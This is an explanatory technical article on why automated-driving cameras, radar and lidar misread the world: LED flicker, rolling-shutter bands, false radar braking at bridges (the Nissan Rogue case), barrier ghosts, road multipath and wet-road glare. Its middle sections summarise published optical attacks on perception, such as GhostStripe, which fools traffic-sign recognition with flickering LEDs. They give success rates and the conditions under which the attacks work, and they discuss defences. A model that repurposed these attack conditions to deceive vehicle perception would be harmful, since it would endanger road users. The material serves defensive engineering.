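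TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* uses the example of a lamp that pulses 90 times a second, a frequency taken from a European standard for electronic road signs. The company, which develops self-driving software and cameras, points out that a frame in which the lamp looks unlit is a particular problem at traffic lights, because radar and lidar cannot detect which colour is lit.

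If each pulse lasts a tenth of the cycle, the lamp is on for 1.1 milliseconds and off for 10. The chance that an exposure misses the light completely is

1 − (pulse length + exposure time) / cycle length

for exposures shorter than the dark interval. The table shows how a longer exposure reduces the number of dark frames but blurs motion. The last column assumes that a car crosses the view at 10 m/s, 20 m from the example camera.

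| Exposure | Frames in which the lamp is dark | Light collected | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 81% | 1× | 0.8 pixels |
| 5 ms | 45% | 5× | 4 pixels |
| 11.1 ms | None | 11× | 9 pixels |

The dark frames come in runs. At 30 frames a second, the camera takes a picture every three cycles of a 90 Hz lamp. If the first exposure falls between pulses, so does the next, and the lamp can appear dark in the images for a long time. If the lamp runs at 91 Hz, the pulses drift slowly relative to the exposures. The lamp then appears lit for about 6 frames and dark for about 24, so it seems to flash once a second, much like a turn signal. Imatest's *Describing Sampling flicker* (2020) describes this as aliasing in time and states that the software must preserve the distinction between emergency lights, which should flash, and brake and tail lights, which should look constant.

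Software can wait for several frames before deciding that a lamp is off. In the 91 Hz example, it would need 25 frames, or 0.8 seconds, to be sure that at least one showed the lamp lit. A car at 50 km/h travels about 12 m in that time. Varying the interval between frames slightly would stop the camera from staying in step with the lamp, but the tracking software would have to allow for the uneven timing.

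A longer exposure solves the problem more directly, because an exposure of one full cycle always collects the same amount of light from the lamp. In daylight, however, an ordinary sensor exposed for 11 milliseconds may saturate, leaving bright areas white and without detail. TIER IV says the sensors in its own cameras can absorb much more light before saturating. This avoids overexposure, but moving objects still blur during the longer exposure.

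Lamp makers can help by using faster pulses, though this would not change lamps already on the road. At 1,000 Hz, a 1-millisecond exposure covers a full cycle. In the US, ATSSA (2021), a road-safety industry association, reported that a proposed edition of the federal manual on signs and signals included a provision on how cameras record LEDs.

Carmakers can also compare how cameras handle flicker before choosing one. *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes measures of how strongly a lamp's brightness varies in the image, how well the camera separates the lamp from the background, and how likely the camera is to suppress the variation. The last of these is the main flicker measure in the published P2020 standard for driver-assistance cameras, according to Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors*. These measures cover only the image, so engineers still have to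 check whether the software reads traffic lights correctly.

### Bands from a rolling shutter

A pulsing lamp leaves bands in a rolling-shutter image, and their spacing depends on how fast the camera reads its rows. If the camera reads 1,080 rows in 20 milliseconds, a 90 Hz lamp produces a bright band every 600 rows, and with an exposure of 1 millisecond each band is about 114 rows high. Bands from a street lamp can cross the whole image at night, and an electronic sign may appear with part of its message missing.

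A longer exposure makes the bands wider and fainter, and they disappear when the exposure covers the lamp's whole cycle. A global shutter, which exposes every row at once, also removes them. But it costs more, and a lamp can still look dark if the whole exposure falls between pulses.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

In high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, many cameras combine a short exposure, which preserves detail in bright areas, with one or more longer exposures, which reveal detail in dark areas. This works well when the light is constant, but if a lamp is on in one exposure and off in another, the software has to combine two conflicting images.

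In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such conflicts by aiming pulsed light at eight cameras. The results varied with each camera's processing. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, even though the researchers were adding light.

The researchers also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a stationary outdoor setup. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone darkened severely. The display showed neither the planned path nor the warning of a blocked path that had appeared in the comparison tests. The researchers did not establish which part of the software was responsible. In their simulations, the effect was strongest in dim surroundings, at short range and with the light pointed almost straight at the camera.

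As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compared the exposures before merging them and rejected any that did not fit the others. On simulated night images, the method found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error fell from about 60% to 13%. The test used the researchers' own processing software, so it does not show how well the method would work in a commercial camera. The method could also reject the only exposure in which an ordinary LED traffic light is lit, because that exposure differs from the rest.

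Some newer sensors avoid the problem by capturing the bright and dark parts of the scene at the same time, for example with two light-sensitive areas in each pixel.

### GhostStripe and traffic signs

Attackers can exploit a camera's rolling shutter to put stripes at chosen places in its images. *Rolling Colors* (2022) describes a laser attack that created coloured stripes over traffic lights in camera images, including in tests on a moving vehicle more than 40 m away.

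Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe GhostStripe, a system for attacking traffic sign recognition, in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. It lights a sign with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. A passing car's camera records coloured stripes across the sign, and the software may mistake it for a different sign. The researchers added a defence and more tests in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2025).

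In the main outdoor test, a car drove past a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. It carried a camera of a type used in the reference design for Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. One version of the attack needed no equipment on the car. On average, the software misread the sign in 81.5% of frames when the researchers designed the stripes with full knowledge of the recognition network, and in 73.4% when they could only observe its output. The software gave the same wrong answer in about half of all frames.

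In the best run of this version, the software gave the same wrong answer in 94% of frames, a figure that is often quoted. A second version required a sensor attached to the victim car's camera cable and let the attacker choose which wrong sign the software reported. It succeeded in about 83% of frames on average and 97% in its best run.

Random coloured stripes almost never changed the software's output in the same test, so the danger came mainly from the stripes' careful design, which an ordinary street lamp would not reproduce. Guo and colleagues also surveyed signs in a city and saw no stripes from flickering street lights, though they cite other research in which accidental stripes impaired image recognition.

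The attack requires knowledge of the camera, works less well in bright light and is likely to fail when direct sun falls on the sign. The researchers tested it at up to 30 km/h. They tested only sign recognition, so the results do not show whether a complete driverless car, which might also have a map, would have run the stop sign.

Exposure time matters most for defence. In laboratory tests, the version of the attack that tries to make the car read a chosen sign failed at every distance when the exposure was 4 milliseconds. The researchers assume that cars use exposures below 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur. But a camera set to 11 milliseconds to capture LED traffic lights would blur the stripes.

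Their software defence, GhostBuster, first looks for horizontal colour boundaries in the image of the sign. It found 95.9% of the attacked signs in the road recordings and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean ones. A neural network trained to do the same job found every attacked sign in artificial images but only 73.8% of those in the real images.

GhostBuster then uses another network to remove the stripes. This restored the correct reading for 70.8% of the signs the software had misread. Finding and removing the stripes took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer designed for vehicles, less than the time between frames at 30 frames a second. The software still misread at least a fifth of the frames in nearly half of the test drives.

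The researchers also considered checking whether the software's reading of the sign stays the same over 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds, but GhostStripe is designed to keep the wrong reading steady. When the check was set to raise false alarms in fewer than 0.2% of ordinary sequences, it missed 73% of attacks by the version that lets the attacker choose which wrong sign is reported. Catching about 70% of them raised the false alarm rate to 5.3%. A second camera with different specifications is a better check in principle, because an attack tuned to one camera usually fails on the other. It helps only if the software does not automatically default to the main camera.

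## False radar echoes from bridges, barriers and the road surface

A radar's own signal can cause errors even when no other radar is nearby. A bridge returns a genuine echo, although the car will pass safely beneath it. A guardrail reflects the signal like a mirror and creates a ghost target behind the rail. The road also reflects the signal, and the reflected wave can cancel the echo of a real object.

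### Metal above and below the road

The steel beams of a bridge form many inside corners, which reflect radio waves straight back to the car, so a bridge can return a stronger echo than a vehicle. The bridge also approaches at the car's own speed, as a stopped truck would, and only its height distinguishes it from the truck.

If the radar cannot measure height, as many older ones cannot, the software could wait for the bridge to leave the radar's beam as the car approaches. If the beam reaches 5 degrees above the horizontal, a bridge 5 m above the radar leaves it when the car is 57 m away. But a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs 52 m to stop. The software would have 5 m, or 0.2 seconds, to notice that the echo had gone before it had to brake.

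Slopes can make the problem worse. Suppose a car climbs a parking ramp that rises 1 m in every 10 m and levels off 10 m ahead. A ceiling beam 27 m ahead and 2.2 m above the upper floor lies on the axis of a radar mounted 0.5 m above the ground. The beam's echo resembles that of a wall, although the car will pass under it.

Rails and steel plates lie so close to the road that even a radar with some height measurement has difficulty detecting their height. At 50 m, a rail 0.5 m below the radar is only 0.6 degrees below the horizontal. This angle produces a phase difference of less than 2 degrees in the two-layer array described in the first section.

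An object can also be harmless because it stands to one side. On a bend with a radius of 300 m, the road 50 m ahead has curved about 4 m to the side, so an object straight ahead at that distance is outside the car's lane. Even on a straight road, an error in the radar's assumed mounting position can make an object outside the lane appear to be in it. In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software could lose its settings and revert to the wrong position. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the trucks could then brake for stationary or slow objects in the left lane. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault.

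### The Nissan Rogue case

The best-documented case of false braking at metal structures concerns the 2017–18 Nissan Rogue and Rogue Sport, ordinary cars with a human driver. In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate them. Its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019) drew on 87 complaints, many about rail tracks or other metal objects. One car had braked twice at the same highway bridge in Michigan. Another had stopped on a rail crossing in New York, and its driver got it moving before a train came.

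When NHTSA granted the petition that September, it counted 843 complaints, 14 reported crashes and no deaths. There were 5 soft-tissue injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. The agency opened investigation PE19-010, which covered about 554,000 vehicles, to find out what caused the braking, how often it happened and whether Nissan's remedy was suitable.

Nissan had released new software in mid-2018, at first mainly for owners who reported the problem. In August 2019 it began inviting all owners to get the update. Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), a notice to dealers, attributes the false braking to "certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses" and states that the campaign is not a safety recall. Dealers reprogrammed both the radar and the driver-assistance computer. The amendment history in Nissan's *False Activation of AEB, FEB,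 or FCW* (2021) shows that in March 2019 the company removed instructions for replacing the radar unit, so it evidently considered new software sufficient.

Nissan told NHTSA in its *Response to PE19-010* (2020) that the system could interpret rail crossings and low overhead structures as targets in the car's path. Every incident Nissan had investigated was specific to a location. That fits a strong echo from a fixed object, but many of the complaints in the petition involved open roads with nothing in sight. Some of those drivers may have overlooked a sign or a slope. Nissan did not say how many complaints it had investigated on site, so its explanation may cover only some of them.

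The crash reports are also uncertain. By March 2020 Nissan knew of 30 alleged minor collisions, some of them in newer models. It inspected 11 of the cars and concluded that emergency braking might have contributed to four of the collisions. The Brake Report's *Nissan Rogue receives 1400 AEB complaints* gives a higher total of complaints, which the Center for Auto Safety obtained through a records request. Nissan's response lists 1,093 consumer complaints and 343 field reports about the Rogue, a total of 1,436, so the higher figure may count some events twice.

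About 291,000 cars, or 56%, had received the update through the campaign by June 2020. Nissan reported a significant fall in the number and rate of complaints about updated cars, and said the new software did not harm the system's original performance. It published no figures for either claim, so outsiders cannot check whether the updated cars miss more real obstacles.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Safety Defect Investigations* still listed the investigation, PE19-010, as open in April 2026, and NHTSA appears not to have released a closing report.

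Owners also sued. According to *Nissan Class Action Lawsuit Decertified*, an article on CarComplaints.com, engineers believed the radar hardware could misread the road on slopes and curves. Nissan refined the software again in 2019, and about 63% of owners of four affected models had that version by August 2022. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that drivers could not sue as groups in ten states. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the court noted some drivers might never have experienced sudden braking. The court also doubted that cars with different software shared one defect. It did not decide whether the cars were defective. Nissan and the drivers reached a settlement in principle in October 2025, according to Law360's *In re Nissan North America, Inc. Litigation*.

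### Ignoring stationary echoes

The classic way to prevent such braking is to ignore stationary objects. If a car travels at 30 m/s, every stationary object straight ahead approaches at 30 m/s, so the software can discard all echoes with that closing speed. This removes echoes from bridges, signs and rails and takes almost no computing power. The method suited early adaptive cruise control, which only had to follow moving traffic while the driver watched for anything else.

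The drawback is that stopped vehicles disappear as well. Software can reduce the problem by continuing to track objects it has already detected in motion, such as a car ahead that brakes to a halt. This doesn't help when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a vehicle that was already stopped.

Under a less drastic rule, the car keeps stationary echoes but brakes for them only if a camera confirms an obstacle. Suppose the radar detects a stopped car 100 m ahead and the camera confirms it at 50 m. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop at 6 m/s². If it brakes on the radar detection alone, it stops 25 m short of the stopped car. If it waits for the camera, it hits the stopped car at 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

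The filter can also remove people who are moving. It needs some tolerance because a 1% error in the car's measurement of its own speed amounts to 0.3 m/s at 30 m/s. A pedestrian who crosses the road at 1.5 m/s, 10 degrees to the side of the car's path, moves at only 0.26 m/s along the radar's line of sight. A filter that removes everything slower than 0.5 m/s along that line would remove the pedestrian.

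Ignoring stationary radar echoes is more acceptable in a car with a driver, who may see a stopped truck that cruise control ignores and brake for it. A driverless car has nobody to correct the mistake, so it has to treat a stationary echo as a possible obstacle and find another way to check whether it came from a bridge.

### Measuring height and mapping structures

One way to distinguish objects at different heights is to use a taller antenna array. The smallest vertical angle the array can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the array's height. To separate a bridge from a truck stopped beneath it at 100 m, where their directions differ by 2.9 degrees, the array needs an effective height of about 8 cm. Separating a rail from an object at the radar's own height, 50 m away, would take an array about 39 cm tall, which is hard to fit behind a bumper.

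These figures apply when the radar receives echoes from two objects at the same distance and relative speed. It can measure the height of a single strong echo more accurately. Finer vertical resolution should therefore help more with overhead structures than with rail crossings.

If a car's map marks a steel bridge, the software can match the radar echo to the bridge and not brake for it. Nissan found that the incidents were specific to certain locations, which suggests that a map would have prevented many of them. It would not have helped at an unmapped structure, such as a steel plate laid over roadworks that morning.

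Software that ignores every echo from the area around a mapped structure can miss a real obstacle. A truck stopped 3 m in front of a bridge produces a separate peak on a radar with a resolution of 0.5 m, but if the car's position on the map is uncertain by 3 m, the software cannot determine which peak belongs to the bridge. A safer design compares the strength, height and number of the echoes with those recorded on earlier drives and ignores only the echoes that match, so an extra echo still counts as a possible obstacle.

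### How a barrier creates a ghost target

A guardrail is smooth compared with the 4-millimetre waves of a car radar, so it reflects them in one direction, as a mirror reflects light (specular reflection). The signal can then reach a vehicle by more than one route (multipath).

Suppose a car is 40 m ahead of the radar in the same lane, and a straight barrier runs 5 m to the right of both. The car's mirror image lies 10 m to the right, as far behind the barrier as the car is in front of it. The route by way of the barrier is as long as a straight line to that image:

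√(40² + 10²) = 41.2 m

A radar signal can travel directly or bounce off another surface, such as a barrier, both on its way to an object and on its way back, which gives four possible combinations of paths. The radar calculates range as half the total distance travelled and places the object in the direction from which the echo arrives.

| Way out | Way back | Measured range | Direction | Apparent position |
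|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 40.0 m | 0° | The real car |
| Barrier | Direct | 40.6 m | 0° | Just beyond the real car |
| Direct | Barrier | 40.6 m | 14° | 39.4 m ahead, 9.9 m to the right |
| Barrier | Barrier | 41.2 m | 14° | 40 m ahead, 10 m to the right |

The two ghosts on the right lie about 5 m behind the barrier. If the barrier were a perfect mirror and the car and the radar's antennas behaved the same in both directions, the ghost in the last row would be 89% as strong as the real echo, because its route is only slightly longer. A real guardrail has a curved profile that scatters some of the power up and down, so its ghosts are weaker.

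A ghost behind a roadside barrier lies off the road, and software that has the barrier's position can often ignore it. But a ghost behind a central barrier appears in the opposite carriageway, moving against the traffic there. On a bend, the barrier crosses the line straight ahead of the car, so a ghost beyond it can seem to be in the car's path.

Bannur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Spatial Divergence and Heavy-Tail Error Analysis of FMCW Radar vs. LiDAR*, looked for false detections in recordings of city traffic in Hyderabad, India. About 1% of 410,000 raw radar detections lay more than 15 m from any surface that the lidar had recorded. They attribute many of these to multipath, but inferred this without tracing the signals' routes. The ten largest errors came from more than 250 m away, beyond the radar's stated range of 200 m, where the lidar may have recorded nothing. The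 15 m limit would also miss the ghosts in the example, which lie within 5 m of the barrier. The study therefore gives little idea of how common ghosts are.

### Telling a ghost from a real vehicle

One test compares the direction in which the signal left with the direction from which it returned. A radar with several transmitting antennas can estimate both. Both angles are 0 degrees for the real car, while the ghost in the third row of the table has an outgoing angle of 0 degrees and a return angle of 14. Ordinary processing treats the two angles as equal, so it does not detect the difference and may place the ghost at the wrong angle.

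Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, estimate the signal's strength on a grid of departure and arrival angles. Noise can hide or distort the peaks on this grid, so they add a mathematical penalty that favours the patterns multipath produces. In numerical experiments this improved the grid substantially, especially when the signal was weak. They have not yet shown that it works on a real road. Their test also misses the ghost in the last row of the table, because a signal that travels by way of the barrier in both directions leaves and returns at 14 degrees, with no mismatch between the two angles.

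That ghost can be identified by its motion. If the real car approaches at 10 m/s, its mirror image approaches at 9.7 m/s along the radar's line of sight, a difference that a 20-millisecond block of chirps can resolve. If the real car moves 3 m left, the ghost moves 3 m right. Software can reflect each suspected ghost across the barrier and check whether a real vehicle stays at the matching position over several frames. A real vehicle on a parallel road could briefly match by coincidence, so a test over too few frames might delete it.

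*RISE* (2025), a method for mapping rooms with a stationary radar, uses the pattern of ranges and directions instead. It treats the nearest strong echo as the real person, then looks for one ghost slightly farther away in the same direction and another at the same range in a different direction. These correspond to the second and third rows of the table. This is much harder on a road than in a room with one person, because with 20 vehicles in view, many unrelated echoes will fit the pattern by chance.

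The tests that rely on a matching real object fail if a truck or a bend hides the vehicle from direct view, and the ghost may then be the only sign of it. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), a study of vehicle detection in tunnels, uses such ghosts to locate hidden vehicles. When the radar reports a point outside the road, the software draws a line from the radar to the point, finds the wall segments that the line crosses and reflects the point back across each one. This yields several possible positions, partly because the radar cannot measure height, and a second stage chooses among them. The calculation requires an accurate model of the walls. Tunnel walls seldom change, but on an open road the reflecting surface can be a passing bus.

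Unlike these methods, which apply explicit geometry, a learned classifier trains on radar points that people or other software have marked as real or false. It can combine clues such as strength, speed and position without a rule for each. Because real points far outnumber ghosts, even a low error rate can remove real points. If a frame contains 200 real points and 10 ghosts, a classifier that removes 90% of the ghosts and 1% of the real points deletes nine ghosts and two real points, which could be the only echoes from a distant pedestrian.

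The training labels can also be wrong. Lidar makes them easy to produce, but a rule based on distance from the nearest lidar surface, like the 15 m limit in the Hyderabad study, would label the ghosts in the barrier example as real. To test a classifier fairly, an engineer should use roads and barriers absent from its training data and count the real objects it deletes as well as the ghosts it removes.

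### When the road cancels an echo

The road lies between the radar and every target, and at a shallow angle it reflects radio waves well. Part of the signal therefore travels by way of the road, and this route is slightly longer than the direct one:

extra distance ≈ 2 × radar height × target height / distance

Reflection off the road at a shallow angle also inverts the wave, so the direct and reflected waves cancel when the reflected wave's extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. With the radar and the target both 0.5 m high, and a wavelength of 3.9 mm at 77 GHz, they cancel when the target is about 128, 64 or 43 m away. Between these distances, the waves reinforce each other and the echo can be 16 times as strong as it would be without the road.

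The gaps are narrower at short range. In this model, the echo falls below a tenth of its normal strength between 118 and 141 m, between 61 and 67 m, and between 41.5 and 44 m. A car closing at 20 m/s crosses the farthest gap in 1.2 seconds and the nearest in 0.13 seconds, so software can easily keep track of an object through the nearest one. Tracking is harder if the car follows a target at a steady 64 m, because the echo may stay weak for as long as the car keeps that distance.

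The model assumes a smooth, flat road and a target that is a single point. Real asphalt has a texture that scatters part of the wave, but this has little effect at long range. By a standard formula, texture with a typical height variation of 1 mm weakens the reflected wave by about 0.3% at 43 m. A coarser surface, with a variation of 5 mm, weakens it by about 7% at the same distance and by less than 1% at 128 m. At 10 m, where the wave meets the road more steeply, the coarser surface weakens it by 73%. Even if the road weakened the reflected wave by 20%, the echo in the middle of a gap would be only about 1/600 of its normal strength.

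Larger unevenness has more effect because it moves the gaps. If the road halfway to the target is 5 cm lower than at either end, the farthest gap shifts from 128 to about 155 m. The gaps also vary with height. For a part of a car 0.8 m above the road, they are at about 205, 103, 68 and 51 m, so that part can return a strong echo while a part at 0.5 m returns almost none. A whole car is therefore more likely to fade than to vanish. The risk of vanishing is greater for small, low objects that return most of their echo from one height.

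Changing the frequency helps little at long range, since moving from 77 to 81 GHz shifts the farthest gap by only 7 m. A second radar mounted 20 cm higher works better because, in the smooth-road model, it receives a stronger echo than normal at the centre of each of the lower radar's three gaps. Its own gaps lie at about 180, 90, 60 and 45 m. A camera or lidar can also cover the gaps, though wet roads and glare cause errors in both.

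Reflection from the road can also distort height measurements. If a radar is 0.5 m above the road, a bridge 5 m above the radar has a mirror image 6 m below the radar. At 100 m, the direct signal arrives from 2.9 degrees above the horizontal and the reflected signal from 3.4 degrees below it. An antenna array too short to separate them can give a height between the two, which may place the bridge at road level.

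The same effect can reveal the bridge's height. As a car approaches, the echo of an object 5.5 m above the road fades out about every 7 m at distances around 100 m, whereas the echo of an object 0.5 m high does not fade out at all between 128 and 64 m. Software can estimate height from this pattern even with a single row of antennas. The method works best for a narrow beam or sign, because the many parts of a large bridge fade at different moments and blur the pattern.

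## Wet roads, mirrors and glare in camera and lidar data

Like radar waves, light reflects off smooth surfaces and creates false objects. Its wavelength is several thousand times shorter than a car radar's, so dry asphalt is rough enough to scatter light even though it reflects radar waves at a shallow angle. Rain fills the texture of the road and leaves a smooth surface of water, which reflects lamps, cars and sky.

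### Why a wet road becomes a mirror at a distance

Water reflects about 2% of the light that falls on it from straight above. As the light arrives at a shallower angle, the share rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Fresnel's equations give the share separately for light that vibrates horizontally and for light that vibrates at right angles to it, which this section calls the vertical part:

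horizontal part reflected = ((cos a − n cos b) / (cos a + n cos b))²

vertical part reflected = ((n cos a − cos b) / (n cos a + cos b))²

Here a is the light's angle from vertical in air, b is its angle from vertical in the water, and n is the refractive index of water, about 1.33. The angles satisfy sin a = n sin b. Sunlight and most lamplight contain equal amounts of both parts, so the total share is the average of the two results.

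At 85 degrees from vertical, water reflects 67% of horizontally polarised light and 49% of vertically polarised light, which averages to 58% for unpolarised light. For a camera 1.4 m above the road, this angle corresponds to a point about 16 m ahead (1.4 m × tan 85°). The reflected share of unpolarised light is 20% at 5 m and 84% at 50 m. A puddle can therefore look transparent beside the car while an identical one farther away looks like a mirror.

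These figures apply to still, flat water. Wind and raindrops ripple the water, and on a damp road the tops of the stones stick out of it. The ripples and stones both spread a lamp's reflection into a long streak that points towards the camera.

### Mirrored lamps, disguised puddles and lost markings

A tail lamp 0.8 m above a wet road has a mirror image 0.8 m below the surface. If the lamp is 50 m ahead, its reflected light reaches the camera from a point on the road about 32 m ahead. Flat water reflects about three quarters of the light at that angle. Software that uses a single camera and assumes the bright spot lies on the road will place it at 32 m. A stereo camera can measure the distance to the mirror image itself and place it 50 m away and below the road, so the software can reject it.

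Puddles are hard to recognise because they have no colour or pattern of their own. When a puddle is 50 m away, the camera's line of sight to it slopes down at 1.6 degrees, and the water reflects whatever lies 1.6 degrees above the horizontal in the same direction. The puddle looks like a white patch if it reflects bright sky, but can look like dry asphalt if it reflects a row of dark trees. As the car approaches, the angle steepens and the puddle reflects a higher part of the scene, so its appearance keeps changing.

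Reflected sky also washes out lane markings. Suppose a marking is four times as bright as the asphalt around it, and the sky near the horizon is ten times as bright as the asphalt. If flat water covers the road 16 m ahead, the camera receives 42% of the light from the road there and 58% of the light from the sky. The marking is then only 1.2 times as bright as its surroundings, and at 50 m the ratio is about 1.06. This estimate ignores the light that the water reflects before it can reach the road. At night, the water reflects most of the car's own headlight beam forward, so little light returns from the markings. It also reflects oncoming headlamps straight into the camera.

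Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested seven lane-detection networks on simulated scenes with reflections from the sun, streetlights and vehicles. They made the streetlights white or yellow to match the colours of lane markings. The reflections reduced the share of correctly located lane points by 4 to 10 percentage points. The F1 score, which counts a lane as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct and also penalises false lanes, fell by 9 to 18 points.

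Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive of the illusions they tested, which is true by the first measure. But reflections lowered the F1 score slightly more, by an average of 13.4 points compared with 12.8 for shadows. Their tests with small robot cars included only shadows and road damage, so the evidence on reflections comes from simulation. Retraining two of the networks on images that contained pieces of difficult scenes raised their accuracy by an average of about 4 points across all the illusions.

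### What a polarizing filter can and cannot remove

Water reflects the horizontal part of light more strongly than the vertical part, so the reflection is partly polarized. A filter that passes only the vertical part weakens the reflection. When light hits the water at 53 degrees from vertical (Brewster's angle), none of the vertical part is reflected, so an ideal filter removes the reflection completely. But a camera mounted 1.4 m above the road views it at this angle only 1.9 m ahead, which is usually under the car's bonnet.

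An ideal polarizing filter also halves the unpolarized light from the rest of the scene, so its benefit depends on how much it weakens the reflection relative to other things in the image.

| Distance ahead | Angle from vertical | Light reflected by flat water | Reduction relative to dry objects | Reduction relative to the road under the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 53° | 4% | 100% | 100% |
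| 5 m | 74° | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| 10 m | 82° | 43% | 25% | 37% |
| 16 m | 85° | 58% | 15% | 31% |
| 30 m | 87° | 75% | 8% | 26% |
| 50 m | 88° | 84% | 5% | 24% |

At 30 m, the filter barely reduces the brightness of a headlamp's reflection relative to the lamp itself. It helps a little more with lane markings, because the water's surface lets more of the vertically polarised light through from the road below. In the example above, a filter would raise the brightness ratio between the marking and the asphalt at 16 m from 1.20 to 1.28. With the filter, the camera needs twice the exposure time, which doubles motion blur, or has to work with a weaker and noisier signal.

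A polarizing filter works much better on reflections of the dashboard in the windscreen. If the glass slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal, a forward-facing camera views it at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, close to Brewster's angle for glass. By the same equations, a filter in the same orientation would reduce the reflection by about 98% relative to the road outside. A black hood between the camera and the glass also blocks dashboard reflections, and it doesn't halve the light as the filter does.

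A polarization camera measures polarization instead of filtering it out. Tiny filters at four angles cover neighbouring pixels, and software compares the brightness of those pixels. At 30 m, light reflected from water is about 8% polarized, which is too little for a fixed filter to be useful but may be enough for the camera to detect the water. But light from the road beneath the water is polarized the other way, so the signal can disappear when the road and the reflected scene are about equally bright.

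Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PolarVis* that polarization cameras cost more and need more calibration and processing. The camera they used produced polarization images with a quarter as many pixels as its colour images. They set the exposure to 47 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels almost a metre. They took their pictures mainly on a campus and not from a moving vehicle, so the pictures do not show how the camera would perform in traffic.

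Huang and colleagues used the pictures to train a network that predicts polarization from an ordinary colour image. Its error in the angle of polarization was 26 degrees, compared with about 45 for random guessing. In a separate set of 990 images of cars, a detector scored 86.3% with the predicted polarization and 87.0% with measured polarization, so the prediction was evidently good enough for that task. But the network relies entirely on the colour image and on patterns learned in training, so it cannot reveal a puddle that looks exactly like dry asphalt in colour, whereas a real polarization camera might.

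### Glare as a loss of contrast

In glare, light from an object still reaches the camera, but too much other light arrives with it for the object to stand out. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 catalogue of sensor faults, lists direct sunlight and its reflections among the causes of saturated sensors and missed targets.

Saturation leaves part of the image white, and software cannot recover the detail there. The sun is about half a degree wide, or 15 pixels in the example camera from the section on striped patterns. A traffic light with a 20 cm lens is 7 pixels wide at 50 m, so the sun can cover it completely.

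Sun glare usually degrades the image well beyond the sun's disc, because the lens scatters some of the light across the image. Dust, scratches and a greasy film on the windscreen scatter more. If the road sends 1,000 units of light to one pixel and a pedestrian in dark clothes sends 500 to another, the road looks twice as bright. Adding 5,000 units of scattered light to both raises the readings to 6,000 and 5,500, so the road looks only 9% brighter.

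Software can subtract an even haze and restore normal-looking contrast, but it cannot remove the noise that the haze added. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. If the units in the example are photons, the road and the pedestrian differ by 500 with or without scattered light. That difference is about 16 times the random variation of the road pixel without scattered light, but only 6 times with it. If the camera then cuts its exposure to a tenth to avoid saturation, the difference falls to only twice the variation.

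A sensor with a high dynamic range avoids much of the saturation, but it still receives light scattered by the lens. If a lamp is 100,000 times as bright as a dark object near it, and the lens spreads 0.01% of the lamp's brightness onto the object, the scattered light is ten times as strong as the object's own. This is true even if the sensor can record a range of a million to one. A clean windscreen and a lens with good anti-reflection coatings would help more here than a better sensor.

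A wet road adds a second source of glare. When the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, its reflection appears on the road about 16 m ahead of the camera, at 58% of the sun's brightness. A hood above the lens does not block light from below, and a polarizing filter reduces this reflection by only 15% relative to dry objects. A second forward camera gives limited protection because the sun shines into both from the same direction. Software can predict the glare, because the time and the car's position and heading determine where the sun will appear.

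### Holes in lidar data

A dry road scatters a lidar's light in many directions, and a small part returns to the sensor. Flat water reflects much of the light away from the car. For a roof-mounted lidar 1.8 m above the road, the light meets the surface at 85 degrees from the vertical about 21 m ahead. Only 42% enters the water, and only 42% of what the road scatters back towards the lidar leaves the water. The echo is therefore at most 17% as strong as from a dry road, which is itself weak at such a shallow angle. If the echo falls below the detection threshold, the point cloud has a hole there.

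*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes missing ground points on wet asphalt to absorption by the water. How much light the water absorbs depends on the lidar's wavelength. Many car lidars work at around 900 nanometres, where a millimetre of water absorbs only a few per cent of the light as it travels at a slant down to the road and back. Others use 1,550 nanometres, where the same film absorbs most of the light.

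*FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) reports recordings of flooded roads at five places around Brisbane, Australia, in which lidar often returned no reliable points across most of the water. A gap in the lidar points can therefore indicate water, but only within the range at which the lidar would detect a dry road. The lidar used in the recordings reliably detects a surface that reflects 10% of the light out to 45 m, so a gap at 60 m would be weak evidence of water.

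If the software treats a missing lidar echo as free space, the car may drive into deep water, but if it treats every missing echo as an obstacle, the car may brake for a shallow puddle.

### Ghosts below the road and behind glass

Light reflected by water on the road can hit another object and return by the same path. The lidar measures the distance along this bent path but plots the point at that distance in a straight line along the original beam, which creates a false point, or ghost. If the rear panel of a car is 30 m ahead and 1 m above the road, its ghost appears 30 m ahead and 1 m below the road. The light reflects off the water about 19 m ahead, both on the way out and on the way back, and loses some strength each time, so the ghost is roughly a third as strong as the real echo.

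A lidar usually produces fewer kinds of ghost than a radar, because its receiver normally accepts light only from the narrow direction in which it sent the pulse. Light that creates a ghost therefore has to follow the same indirect path out and back.

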